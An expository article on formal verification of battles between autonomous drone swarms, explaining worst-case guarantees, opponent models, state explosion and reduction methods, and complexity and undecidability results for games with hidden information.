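# Worst-case verification of battles between two autonomous swarms, and how far it scales

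## What a worst-case guarantee for a battle between two swarms would say

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. Chip designers and railway-signalling engineers use it to rule out serious faults that are too rare for testing to find. Worst-case verification of a battle between two swarms of autonomous drones aims to prove that the defending swarm meets some requirement whatever the attacking swarm does.

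*UAV Swarm Tactics* (Gaertner, 2013), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes a swarm as a network of unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs) that can all communicate with one another and organise themselves to carry out a common mission. It uses the term swarm-versus-swarm for a scenario in which the intruders are also numerous and just as capable. By convention, Blue is the force whose software the analyst knows and wants to verify, and Red is the opponent. Blue has m units and Red has n.

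The usual alternative to proof is testing, in the field or in simulation. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) surveys formal methods for robots and concludes that testing and simulation alone do not give enough evidence to certify autonomous robots, which depend on sophisticated decision-making software. Its case studies include a foraging robot swarm, three robots carrying an object to a goal, and, closest to a battle, one wrong-way driver who threatens two self-driving cars on a three-lane road.

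### Models, states and properties

A proof applies to a model, which is a mathematical description of the units and how they move, sense and shoot, and leaves out everything else. A unit's local state is its condition at one moment. For an interceptor drone, this might consist of its position on a grid of 100 cells, its heading (one of four), its remaining rounds (zero, one or two), and whether it is pursuing or returning. That makes 100 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 2,400 local states, plus one for "destroyed". The number of local states per unit is written k. A joint state lists the local states of all m + n units, and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of units.

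A run is a sequence of joint states in which each state follows from the previous one by moves that the model permits. A policy is the rule by which a unit or a force picks its moves. Blue's policy is its software, so the analyst can write it into the model. The analyst doesn't have Red's software, so the model has to contain a set of permitted behaviours instead, called the opponent model. For example, it might allow attackers to fly in any direction at up to 40 metres per second, but not to carry a weapon that can hit an interceptor.

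A property is a statement that is true or false of each run, such as "no two interceptors ever collide". Model checking decides by exhaustive search whether every run of the model has the property. The model checker usually searches symbolically, handling large sets of states as formulas instead of visiting states one at a time. If some run breaks the property, the model checker can normally produce a counterexample, which is a step-by-step record of such a run. Engineers often find a counterexample more useful than confirmation that the property holds.

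Real drones are too complicated to model exactly, so analysts simplify, and how they simplify determines whether a proof about the model also holds for the real system. An over-approximation is a simpler model that has at least all the behaviours of the real system. Suppose that real attackers need two seconds to reverse course but can do it instantly in the model. Any proof that Blue copes with the instant turn also covers the slow one. However, the search may report a false alarm, a breach of the defence that depends on a turn no real drone can make. If a simplification instead removes behaviours, a breach found in the model is real, but a proof no longer carries over to the real system, because the omitted behaviours may include an attack that would succeed.

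A worst-case result is a proof that a property holds for every behaviour the opponent model allows, with no probabilities attached to those behaviours. The proof covers only that model, so if Red brings a jammer and the model contains none, the proof is still valid but the site has no guarantee.

### The defended site and three claims about it

Suppose m Blue interceptors guard a site that n Red attackers are trying to reach. The interceptors all run the same software and coordinate with each other. Three claims about this battle differ in how many units they concern.

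- **The unit claim.** No interceptor ever fires outside a marked box of airspace.
- **The duel claim.** An interceptor that starts in a given zone catches a given attacker before that attacker reaches the site.
- **The force claim.** At most q attackers reach the site.

The unit claim covers one Blue drone and treats everything else, including Red, as its surroundings. It is the easiest of the three claims to prove, because it may be enough for the software to check just before firing whether the drone is outside the box and, if so, block the shot. The claim can hold even if Blue is totally defeated, since an interceptor that never fires satisfies it.

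The attacker's choices begin to matter in the duel claim, because the attacker can swerve, feint or wait. Whether the claim holds depends mostly on the starting zone. If both drones fly at the same speed and some part of the site is nearer to the attacker than to the interceptor, the attacker can fly straight there and arrive first, however clever the pursuit. An attacker might also turn away and never come back, in which case an interceptor of equal speed may never catch it. The duel claim is therefore best read as guaranteeing only that the attacker never reaches the site uncaught.

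Only the force claim is about the defenders' mission. Proving the duel claim for every pair of drones would not prove the force claim, because an interceptor busy with one attacker is not available for the next.

### The quantifiers of the force claim

Written out in full, the force claim is about every size of battle and every Red behaviour:

∀m ∀n ∀ρ ∈ R(n): leak(β, ρ, m, n) ≤ q(m, n)

The symbol ∀ means "for all". β is Blue's policy, R(n) is the set of behaviours that the opponent model allows for n attackers, and ρ is any behaviour in that set. The leak is the largest number of attackers that can reach the site when Blue follows β and Red follows ρ, over all permitted starting positions and sensor errors.

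A bound q that covers all force sizes has to depend on m and n. If each interceptor carries four rounds and each round destroys at most one attacker, m interceptors destroy at most 4m attackers. When all n attackers head for the site, at least n − 4m get through, so q can't be lower than that. For example, one interceptor facing 1,000 attackers lets in at least 996 under any policy. The bound q = n is always true but tells us nothing useful, because it allows every attacker through. Useful force claims either set q between n − 4m and n, or keep q constant and cover only battles in which Blue has enough units, such as those with m ≥ n.

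Without "for all ρ", the claim would be only that Blue holds against one particular attack, or against attacks drawn from some distribution, and Red need not attack in either way.

Without "for all n", the guarantee covers a raid of only one size. Red decides how many drones to send, so a Red commander who learns that Blue's proof covers only 50 attackers has a reason to send 51. A proof for 50 attackers also covers smaller raids, with the bound for 50, if the opponent model lets attackers stay out of sensor range for the whole battle.

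Without "for all m", the proof applies to a Blue force of exactly one size. Launch failures are ordinary, and unless the model includes them, a proof for 50 interceptors does not cover 49. It does not cover 51 either, because an extra interceptor can crowd a flight path, force a neighbour to swerve, or join a chase that another drone was already handling while a different attacker gets past.

For fixed m and n, the model is finite, at least if positions are cells on a grid, so model checking can in principle decide whether the guarantee holds. If the guarantee must hold for all m and n, there are infinitely many cases, and exhaustive search alone cannot check them all.

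### How the claim differs from a test result and from an average

Gaertner's thesis uses simulation to estimate one swarm's chance of beating another. It pits 50 Blue UAVs against 50 Red ones, and each side has a home base to protect. Every UAV follows a small set of rules for motion, combat and cooperation with its teammates, with no central controller. Gaertner varied a dozen factors, including the starting positions, how many UAVs a swarm would assign to each enemy it detected, and a weight that set how far a swarm preferred attack to defence. Statistical analysis of repeated random (Monte Carlo) runs showed how each factor changed Blue's chance of success. The two swarms' attack-defence weights mattered most. The thesis also models the battle as a Markov process, in which the next step depends only on the present state and on fixed probabilities. This second model first works out one-against-one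 combat, then uses the results to calculate the probability that Blue wins the larger battle.

These statements apply to a Red force that follows Gaertner's rules with some setting of the parameters. One is a useful warning to defenders that a smaller swarm with a strong preference for attack can concentrate on the high-value target and destroy it, though it takes heavy losses. But Red could use an enormous number of tactics outside those rules, and the simulation provides no information about them.

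Running more simulated battles does not provide a worst-case guarantee. Suppose a Red manoeuvre gets 20 attackers through to the site, and a simulated Red that picks its moves at random uses it once in 10,000 battles. A test campaign of 1,000 battles has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. The manoeuvre adds only 20/10,000, or 0.002 attackers per battle, to the average leak, which is too little to show after rounding. The one-in-10,000 probability comes from the simulator's random choices, so it does not predict how often a real Red would use the manoeuvre. A Red planner who discovers it will use it every time, and the leak will then be 20.

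Some uncertain events in a battle do have a stable frequency, however, and should not be treated as hostile. For example, a missile may hit 90% of the time. If the model allows each shot to hit or miss without giving probabilities, the worst case is that every shot misses and all n attackers arrive, so the only provable bound is q = n. The solution is to assign probabilities to the hardware's performance but not to Red's behaviour. The force claim then becomes that, for every Red behaviour, the probability that more than q attackers reach the site is at most, say, 1%. This is still a worst-case result in the sense used above, since Red may choose the behaviour that makes this probability as large as possible.

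### Checking a policy and finding one

So far β, Blue's software, has been fixed, and the question is whether it satisfies the property. Since the software determines Blue's moves, only Red's moves, chance and sensor error can vary. A model checker looks for a sequence of Red moves that breaks the property.

A different question is whether any good policy exists. Gaertner gives an example of the choice that a designer faces. A defending UAV that finds several intruders can attack at once, or it can track them and call for help until its teammates have gathered. Either rule, spelled out for every situation, is a policy that an analyst could check. Finding a policy means searching through all such rules for one that works:

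∃β ∀ρ: leak(β, ρ, m, n) ≤ q

The symbol ∃ means "there exists", and it must come first because the reversed order, ∀ρ ∃β, would let Blue choose its policy after learning Red's plan. For example, suppose one interceptor defends a site against one attacker, and the two approaches to the site are so far apart that the interceptor must commit to one before it can see which the attacker has taken. The reversed statement is true, because for each approach there is a position that stops the attacker. But the interceptor can't guarantee the site's defence, because no single position covers both approaches.

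A failed check rules out only the policy being checked, and a better one may exist. If a complete search finds no policy, the site is indefensible under the model's assumptions, and Blue needs more interceptors, faster ones or a less ambitious q. Over-approximation weakens this second conclusion, because the modelled Red may have abilities that the real Red lacks. Searching for a policy is also harder in general than checking one, because the program must consider the choices of two sides with opposite aims.

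### Swarms in service and the American testing rule

Coordinated drones are already used in combat, though mostly in a more modest form than the example. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe Ukrainian operations in which software identifies the drone best placed to continue a mission, and a human operator confirms the target and decides whether to engage. They write that software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. This is an industry figure, since they develop such systems themselves, and it doesn't include the size of any swarm. In the United States, a Department of War memo of July 2026, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, places swarming software and defences against unmanned systems in one portfolio. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to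 firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that planning for an autonomous warfare command now had deadlines, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command.

American policy on testing such weapons requires less than a worst-case guarantee, but it does specify the kind of adversary to test against. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, calls for verification and testing that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The 2012 version used "ensure" instead of "provide sufficient confidence", and Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, called the change a softer requirement. The phrase about countermeasures was also new in 2023. It is in effect an opponent model in ordinary language, and testers must decide which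 countermeasures are practicable. The directive also requires analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior" and provides for further tests when a software change creates new operating states. It recommends modelling and simulation but does not require proof. These testing rules apply to the defended site, even though supervised weapons that protect a staffed installation from saturation attacks are exempt from the senior-level review that most autonomous weapons need.

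The text may change soon, or may already have changed. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns about any revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". In mid-August, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still carried the January 2023 version.

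## How the number of joint states grows, and which reductions help

How far exhaustive search works in practice for fixed m and n depends on the number of joint states. One unit has k local states. A second unit can be in any of its own k local states whatever its neighbour is doing, so the pair has k × k joint states, and each further unit multiplies the total by k again. If Blue and Red units have the same number of local states, a battle of m against n therefore has

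k^(m+n)

joint states. Computer scientists call this exponential growth state explosion.

If each drone has only four local states, such as waiting, pursuing, returning and destroyed, a battle with 50 drones on each side has 4^100, or about 1.6 × 10^60, joint states. Some of these are unreachable, but the number of reachable states usually still grows exponentially with the number of drones.

According to *A Comprehensive History of μCRL and mCRL2* (2026), which covers a family of verification tools, explicit search (visiting states one at a time) can now generate more than 100,000 states per second. At that speed, a battle of eight against eight takes about 12 hours, ten against ten takes about four months, and fifty against fifty takes 5 × 10^47 years. Explicit search can run hundreds of times faster on graphics processors than on ordinary ones, as *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms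 for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking* (2025) notes. But each added drone multiplies the number of states by four, so a speedup of 256, or 4^4, allows only four more drones in total in the same time.

A cleverer algorithm cannot solve the problem in every case either. An engineer describes a battle compactly, as a program for each unit, but the model checker must check the exponentially larger model this description generates. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that checking a system composed of many small components is PSPACE-complete, which means that all known algorithms take exponential time on some inputs. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) discusses the harder question of what a group of agents can force to happen. If every agent sees the whole state, this question can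 be answered in time polynomial in the number of joint states. But it is EXP-complete in the size of the compact description, so it provably has no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in that size. Every reduction therefore relies on some special structure in the system and fails without it.

### Counting units instead of naming them

Symmetry reduction requires interchangeable units. If all interceptors have the same software and hardware, swapping the states of interceptors 3 and 8 does not change how many attackers can reach the site. The model checker can group all joint states that differ only by such swaps and examine one member of each group. The property being checked must also be unaffected by swaps, which rules out "interceptor 3 survives". *Model Repair via Symmetry* (2022) explains that when both conditions hold, the checking time is proportional to the size of the reduced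 model.

If the units in a swarm are identical, the swarm's state can be described by how many units are in each local state. For 50 drones with four local states, each possible set of counts corresponds to a row of 50 dots and three dividers, with the dividers splitting the dots into four batches. The row has 53 places, and choosing three of them for the dividers fixes the counts, so there are C(53,3) = 23,426 possibilities. Two such swarms have 23,426², or about 5.5 × 10^8, joint states, and a search that visits 100,000 states per second covers them all in about an hour and a half.

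In general, m identical units with k states each have C(m+k−1, k−1) lists. For a fixed k, this number grows only polynomially with m, so large forces of simple units are manageable. It grows much faster with k, as the figures for 50 against 50 show.

| Local states per unit | Joint states | Combinations of counts | Time to visit all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^60 | 5.5 × 10^8 | 1.5 hours |
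| 6 | 6.5 × 10^77 | 1.2 × 10^13 | 4 years |
| 10 | 10^100 | 1.6 × 10^20 | 50 million years |
| 100 | 10^200 | 1.8 × 10^80 | 6 × 10^67 years |

With 100 local states per unit, two sides of 50 units have 10^200 joint states. Treating units on the same side as interchangeable merges at most 50! × 50!, or about 9 × 10^128, joint states into one, so more than 10^71 remain. The interceptor described earlier has 2,401 local states. Counting only how many interceptors are in each local state still leaves about 6 × 10^104 possibilities for fifty interceptors, before any attackers are added. *Efficient Symmetry Reduction and the Use of State Symmetries* (2010) calls this the local state-space explosion problem.

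Two interceptors that are identical at launch stop being interchangeable as soon as one of them fires, takes damage or flies somewhere else. Counting remains valid if the local state includes ammunition, damage and position, but each of these multiplies k, the number of local states. Three ammunition levels, three damage levels and 100 cells give 900 local states. If the local state also records which attacker an interceptor is pursuing, k grows with the number of attackers, and the analyst can no longer count the two sides separately, because it matters which attacker has a pursuer. A tie-breaking rule such as "the lowest-numbered interceptor takes the target" removes the symmetry altogether.

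In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, Konur, Dixon and Fisher studied 100 to 500 foraging robots by counting how many were in each local state, and wrote that they could not otherwise have verified even tens of robots. Each robot is searching, grabbing food, depositing it, heading home without food, or resting. With these five local states, 100 robots have about 4.6 million possible lists of counts. But the robots also have timers, which the experiments set to 50 seconds in every state, so an exact model with one-second steps would need about 250 local states, and 100 robots would then have about 10^89 lists. They avoided this by calculating the average number of robots that should move between states at each step and rounding to whole numbers. This leaves out runs in which an unusual number of robots fail at once, so the results are not worst-case results even for a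 swarm without an enemy.

### Searching whole sets of states at once

Symbolic search usually stores its sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD is a graph in which each node tests one bit of the joint state, such as whether attacker 4 is alive, and has one outgoing edge for each answer. Following the edges that match a given state leads to a terminal marked 1 if the state is in the set and 0 if it is not. The software stores identical parts of the graph only once, so a set with a regular structure can contain a huge number of states and still need few nodes.

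The model checker combines a BDD for the initial states with another for the permitted moves to get a single BDD for all the states that the system can reach in one step. It repeats this until no new states appear, and then tests whether any state it has reached violates the property.

Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, applied the method to a complete two-sided contest. In Connect Four, players take turns dropping discs into a board with seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a line wins. A forward pass computed the set of positions that can occur after each move, up to the maximum of 42 moves. These sets contain 4,531,985,219,092 positions in total. A backward pass then classified the positions, working back from the end of the game. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost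 for the opponent. The computation took 47 hours on a single processor core with 128 GB of memory, and it gives the result of best play from every position.

About 60 million BDD nodes are enough to represent all the positions, or one node for every 76,000 positions. This compression depends on how the bits encode a position. With the more obvious encoding, which uses two bits per cell, Böck's machine ran out of memory. Edelkamp and Kissmann had already proved that for this encoding the work grows exponentially with the smaller side of the board, regardless of the order in which the diagram tests the bits. With Böck's program, adding a seventh row still raised the time needed just to count the positions from under four hours to almost 45.

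Compared with these 4.5 × 10^12 positions, the state counts that Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, report seem impossibly large. Their robots move along straight tracks with faulty position sensors, and each must halt inside a goal region. The property is that whenever a robot halts, it knows that every other robot is in the region. The model checker MCMAS gave these results on an ordinary PC:

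| Robots | Joint states | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 201 | under 1 second |
| 30 | 1.26 × 10^27 | 18 seconds |
| 60 | 3.59 × 10^57 | 868 seconds |
| 90 | not known | model unfinished after one hour |

The 60-robot instance has about as many joint states as a battle of 48 four-state drones against 48, and MCMAS finished it in under 15 minutes. However, each robot has its own track, and although the robots keep in step, none can block, chase or damage another. When units hardly affect each other, a BDD can encode them one after another, and its size is closer to the sum of the sizes of the units' separate diagrams than to their product. Even so, the method failed somewhere between 60 and 90 robots. Kouvaros and Lomuscio used these timings to argue for cutoffs, which make it unnecessary to build the large instances.

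Units in a battle depend heavily on each other. Suppose that Blue's policy never sends two of its 50 interceptors after the same one of 50 attackers, and that a BDD tests the interceptors' targets in order. After the first 25 interceptors, the diagram needs a different node for each set of 25 attackers they might be chasing, because each set leaves different targets for the rest. There are C(50,25), or about 1.3 × 10^14, such sets, so this rule alone takes about two million times as many nodes as a BDD of all Connect Four positions. If the interceptors chose their targets independently, the diagram would need only one node at that point.

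### Skipping equivalent orders of events

When units act one at a time, much of the state space comes from the order in which they act. Suppose ten interceptors in different parts of the sky each advance by one cell. They can move in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which pass through 2^10 = 1,024 joint states and all end in the same one. If the property doesn't depend on the intermediate states, the model checker can follow a single order through 11 joint states. Partial-order reduction does this systematically for independent actions, which don't prevent each other and have the same result in either order.

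An opponent makes it harder to tell which orderings of actions are safe to skip, since a skipped state might have given the opponent a chance to intervene. *Stubborn Set Reduction for Two-Player Reachability Games* (Bønneland, Jensen and colleagues, 2019) gives conditions under which the reduction preserves both players' winning strategies. One condition is that the model checker must keep every available action in any state where both players can act, so it can skip actions only in states where just one player can act.

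In their measurements, the effect of the reduction varies widely between models. It cut the stored states from 117 million to 13,000 in a model of a manufacturing workflow. It removed 92% of the states in a model of the Danish railway station Lyngby, but only 2% in one production-line model. The case most like a battle is a game about road junctions, in which a controller sets the speeds of cars and the environment tries to make them collide. There the reduction removed 70% of the states for 11 cars and 31% for 21 cars on longer roads. With four local states per unit, removing 70% of the states makes room for less than one extra unit.

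These methods can also be wrong. Bønneland and colleagues had published an earlier version whose conditions were not sufficient, and Thomas Neele found a counterexample to one of its claims. An unsound reduction could skip every run in which the attackers get through, and the model checker would then report a false guarantee.

In combat, the actions of units that share a target are not independent. If two interceptors fire at the same attacker, the earlier shot destroys it and the later one wastes a round, so the order of the shots changes the resulting joint state. If the explosion can damage nearby drones, the shot also depends on every movement around it. At most moments in a battle both sides can act, and the condition about shared initiative then rules out any reduction.

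An analyst can avoid that condition by making the sides take turns. If Red moves second in each round, it can react to Blue's latest move, which gives it more information than a real attacker would have. A proof that Blue's policy works against this Red therefore also holds against a real attacker. Alternatively, all units can move at once. This removes the different orders in which units could move, but each unit still has a choice of moves. If each of 50 attackers has five possible moves, one joint state can have 5^50, or about 9 × 10^34, successors.

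### Looking only for short attacks

Bounded model checking gives up on covering runs of every length and asks whether Red can break the property within t steps. The tool writes the question as one logical formula:

Init(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₜ₋₁, sₜ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₜ))

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The formula is satisfiable if a sequence of permitted steps leads from a permitted initial state s₀ to a bad state, for example one in which more than q attackers have arrived. A program called a SAT solver searches for such a sequence. Any solution is a counterexample that engineers can replay. If there is no solution, Blue's policy is safe for t steps.

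The formula is small compared with the state space, but solving it can take exponential time. A drone with four local states needs two bits, so a joint state of 100 drones needs 200 bits. A 60-step battle has 61 joint states, including the initial one, and needs 12,200 bits, plus some for the moves. Solvers work best when each decision settles many others. In a battle with shared targets and hit-or-miss shots, many decisions remain unsettled, and proving that no attack exists can be far harder than finding one.

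The bound suits combat fairly well, because drones run out of fuel or battery power. If every drone must land within 20 minutes and each step lasts one second, a proof for 1,200 steps covers the whole battle. A proof for only 600 steps would miss an attack that Red launches after waiting out of range for ten minutes. The formula assumes that Blue's policy is fixed. To search for a policy, the tool has to determine whether Blue has a move such that, for every Red reply, Blue has another move, and so on. This needs alternating quantifiers, which an ordinary SAT solver doesn't handle.

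### The largest recent instances

Exhaustive results from 2025 and 2026 are still far from 50 against 50, except where the units are unusually easy to separate or count. *Compressing Correct-by-Design Synthesis for Stochastic Homogeneous Multi-Agent Systems with Counting LTL* (2026) has the largest result by number of joint states. It tests a method for finding policies on 3 to 18 agents with 100 local states each. Eighteen such agents have 10^36 joint states, yet time and memory grew only about linearly with the number of agents. But the agents are identical and have no opponent, and the requirements concern only how many agents are in a given region, such as keeping all of them within an interval for six time steps.

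The systems checked are much smaller when agents interact more closely. *TraceFix* (2026) checks protocols by which AI agents share locks and exchange messages. The largest protocol has seven agents and 7.7 million states, and every check finished within a minute. *ATL*AS* (2025), a tool that determines what a group of agents can force to happen, handled just over three million states in under an hour and a half. *Verse* (2026), which also models continuous motion, took 90 seconds for seven agents.

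*Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim, Jamroga and colleagues, 2025) models an election based on Estonia's, in which the adversary is a coercer who threatens to punish voters who don't follow instructions. With one candidate and no second votes, the exact model had about 110 states for one voter, 5,500 for two, 270,000 for three and 13 million for four, so each additional voter multiplied the total by about 50. With five voters, the model checker used up its 32 GB of memory. Kim and colleagues then removed variables to get an over-approximation. Growth was still exponential, but each additional voter multiplied the states by only about ten, which made it possible to check seven voters. Removing the wrong variables saved nothing. The coercer is also a weak opponent, because it punishes voters by a fixed rule. When the model let people vote again,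 the model checker found a counterexample to one of the properties in less than a second, however many voters there were, because a search can stop when it finds a flaw, while a proof has to cover every state.

Böck's solution of Connect Four allows the opponent any legal move. The game has 4.5 trillion positions, about as many as the joint states of 21 four-state drones in a battle of roughly ten against eleven. Connect Four is easier to solve than a battle of that size because the players move in turn, see the whole board and can never remove a disc.

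Published models of drone attacks are smaller still. *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled By Epistemic Process Calculus* (2025) presents swarms as a key combat strategy and mentions enemy interference as one of their challenges, but in its case study three drones controlled by a ground station attack one target. The only actions in the model are messages from the station and attacks by the drones, so the target cannot act.

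## Why an opponent that chooses and hides makes the problem harder

In a search for a Blue policy, a single bad run proves little, because Blue might have avoided it by moving differently a few steps earlier. Even if the sizes of both forces are fixed and known, the difficulty of this search depends heavily on what each unit can see.

### Games in which both sides see everything

Suppose that the sides take turns and that every unit knows the whole joint state. The battle is then a game on a graph, in which each node is a joint state plus a record of whose turn it is, and each edge is a permitted move. Backward induction, which Böck used to solve Connect Four, finds the winner from every node:

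1. Mark every node in which more than q attackers have reached the site.
2. Mark every node where Red is to move and at least one move leads to a marked node.
3. Mark every node where Blue is to move and all moves lead to marked nodes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to mark.

Red can force a breach from any marked node, and Blue can hold from any other node by always moving to an unmarked one. The marked set is called the attractor, and computing it takes time proportional to the number of edges (*Generalised Reachability Games Revisited*, 2025). In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on such games, Fijalkow (2026) calls this linear-time method the book's most fundamental result.

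The graph itself grows exponentially with the number of units, even if Red has only one. *The guarding game is E-complete* (Šámal and Valla, 2011) studies guards who move inside a protected region while one intruder tries to step onto an unguarded cell there. Suppose the region and its surroundings have 100 cells each. With three interchangeable guards there are about 34 million positions, and a program that visits 100,000 per second needs six minutes to visit them all. With ten guards there are 8.5 × 10^15 positions, and the same program needs 2,700 years.

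Šámal and Valla proved that no algorithm can avoid this growth in general. They showed that the guarding game is complete for the class E, which contains the problems that a computer can solve in time 2^(cn) for some constant c, where n is the length of the input. This means that the game is in E and that every other problem in E can be translated into it. Some problems in E are known to need exponential time, so any algorithm for the guarding game must take nearly exponential time on infinitely many inputs. *Cops and Robbers is EXPTIME-complete* (2013) proves a similar result for a game in which several pursuers try to catch one fugitive.

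Shooting is hard to plan even if no unit moves. *On the Complexity of Two-Player Attrition Games Played on Graphs* (Furtak and Buro, 2010) describes a game in which each unit has a health value and an attack power, and a graph fixes which units can shoot at which. In every round, all units choose targets simultaneously, and each target loses health equal to the total attack power aimed at it. A side wins if it destroys all enemy units and keeps at least one of its own.

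The problem is easy when one unit fights many. To take as little damage as possible, the lone unit should rank its enemies by attack power divided by the number of rounds needed to destroy them, and shoot them in that order, highest first. For example, suppose it can destroy one enemy with attack power 3 in two rounds and another with attack power 5 in five rounds. The ratios are 1.5 and 1, so it should shoot the enemy with attack power 3 first. It then takes 41 points of damage, compared with 46 in the other order.

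With many units on both sides, deciding whether one side has a sure win is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Furtak and Buro proved this by turning logical formulas of the form "there is an x such that for every y there is a z…" into battles. White chooses which of two of its own units to save for each "there is", and Black chooses which White units to kill for each "for every". White's survivors then attack the units that stand for the parts of the formula, and White wins exactly when the formula is true. Furtak and Buro's algorithm fills in a table with one entry for each combination of health values. For five units against five, with ten health levels each, the table has ten billion entries, and each entry can involve almost ten million combinations of targets.

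Because both sides choose at the same moment, the best policy sometimes has to be random. Furtak and Buro give an example with two units on each side, where each side can sensibly open by concentrating its fire on one enemy or splitting its fire between both. Black wins if the sides open differently, and the battle is a draw if they open alike. Any fixed opening guarantees Black only a draw, since White may open the same way, but if Black chooses its opening by coin toss, it wins half of the battles on average.

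### What hidden information adds

If Blue's interceptors pool all their sensor data but can't always see the attackers, Blue has to keep track of every joint state that fits its observations so far. For one attacker that could be in any of 100 cells, Blue might have to consider 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) sets of possible cells, compared with 100 positions if it could always see the attacker.

*Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) compares games with full and partial information when the input lists the whole graph. If both players see everything, deciding whether a player can force the game into a target state is in P, meaning that a computer can do it in polynomial time. If one player sees only part of the state, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so it provably needs exponential time. Storing only the largest sets of possible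 states saves some work but still takes exponential time in the worst case. The smaller sets can be dropped because a policy that works when the attacker may be in any of ten cells also works when it may be in any of five of those ten.

Without a reliable radio link, the interceptors cannot pool everything they see, and each has to act on its own observations. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, study teams with a common goal, private observations and no opponent. Chance events have known probabilities, and there are fewer steps than states. Deciding whether such a team has policies whose average score reaches a given threshold is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. NEXP contains the problems for which a correct guess, perhaps exponentially long, can be confirmed in exponential time. For two agents, the guess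 is a pair of tables, one for each agent, that list what to do after every possible sequence of observations. If each step brings one of two possible readings, 30 steps give more than a billion sequences.

For a single agent with a partial view, the same question is only PSPACE-complete. A single agent can plan separately for each sequence of readings. With two interceptors, the best move for one depends on what the other will do, which depends on readings the first has not seen. All the entries in both tables therefore have to be chosen together.

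Bernstein and colleagues' proof uses the puzzle of covering an enormous square board with tiles, subject to rules about which tiles may be neighbours. Each agent privately receives one random location on the board and names a tile for it. If the two locations are the same or adjacent and the tiles don't fit, the team is penalised. Neither agent knows the other's location, so they can be sure of avoiding penalties only if they agree beforehand on a correct tiling of the whole board. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. If NEXP is larger than EXP, as most theorists believe, these problems need more than exponential time.

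In *Competition adds complexity*, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2007) add an opposing team and ask whether Blue's units have policies that give each of them a positive average score whatever policies Red's units follow. The force claim with hit probabilities fits this form. Suppose every Blue unit scores +1 in each battle but loses 100 if more than q attackers get through. Each unit's average score is then positive exactly when the probability of such a breach is below 1%.

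If each team has at least two members, the problem is complete for NEXP^NP. This class allows an exponentially long guess, as NEXP does, and also single-step answers to questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Here the guess is Blue's policies, and the NP question is whether any Red policies defeat them. That question is exponentially long because it must describe how Blue responds to every history.

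Goldsmith and Mundhenk left open how hard the problem is when one or both sides have a single member. In *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Allen (2015) proves that the problem is NEXP^NP-complete for teams of any size, but only requires Blue's policies to work when Red also expects to gain. A worst-case guarantee must also hold when Red is willing to lose every drone.

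Bernstein and colleagues, like Goldsmith and Mundhenk, measure difficulty relative to the size of a complete table of joint states and moves. For a battle, this table already grows exponentially with the number of units, so hidden information adds to the difficulty caused by state explosion.

### When no algorithm exists

If a battle can last forever and the units can remember everything they have seen, the search for a Blue policy may be undecidable. In *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, Pnueli and Rosner (1990) studied distributed synthesis, the task of programming several processors so that together they meet a specification whatever inputs arrive from outside. They proved that no algorithm can always tell whether such programs exist.

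The smallest undecidable example has two processors, which receive separate inputs and do not communicate. Finkbeiner and Schewe showed in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* that the problem is undecidable exactly when the layout contains an "information fork", in which two processors each receive something from outside that the other cannot fully deduce. Two interceptors with separate cameras and no radio link form an information fork. If one of them receives everything the other sees, there is no fork, and an algorithm can solve the problem.

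Dima and Ţiplea's *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) finds the same barrier in strategic logic, a formal language for statements about what a group of agents can force to happen. The result needs only three agents. Two teammates, each with a partial view and perfect memory, try to keep a condition true forever against an opponent who sees everything. The proof builds a game that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape. The opponent's choices determine which tape cell a run is about. A teammate cannot distinguish certain runs about neighbouring cells, so it must act the same way in all of them, and this forces the team to update the tape correctly. The team can keep the condition true forever exactly when the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every machine.

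Restrictions on who knows what can make the problem decidable again, but solving it usually still takes a very long time. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, prove decidability for certain cases in which the agents form a hierarchy, with each one seeing at least as much as the next. For distributed synthesis with hierarchical layouts, Pnueli and Rosner showed that the running time is non-elementary, which means no fixed tower of exponentials bounds it. In *Asynchronous Games over Tree Architectures* (Genest, Gimbert and colleagues, 2012), processes exchange everything they know about the past whenever they communicate. If the communication links form a tree, an algorithm exists, but its running time gains another exponential with each level of the tree.

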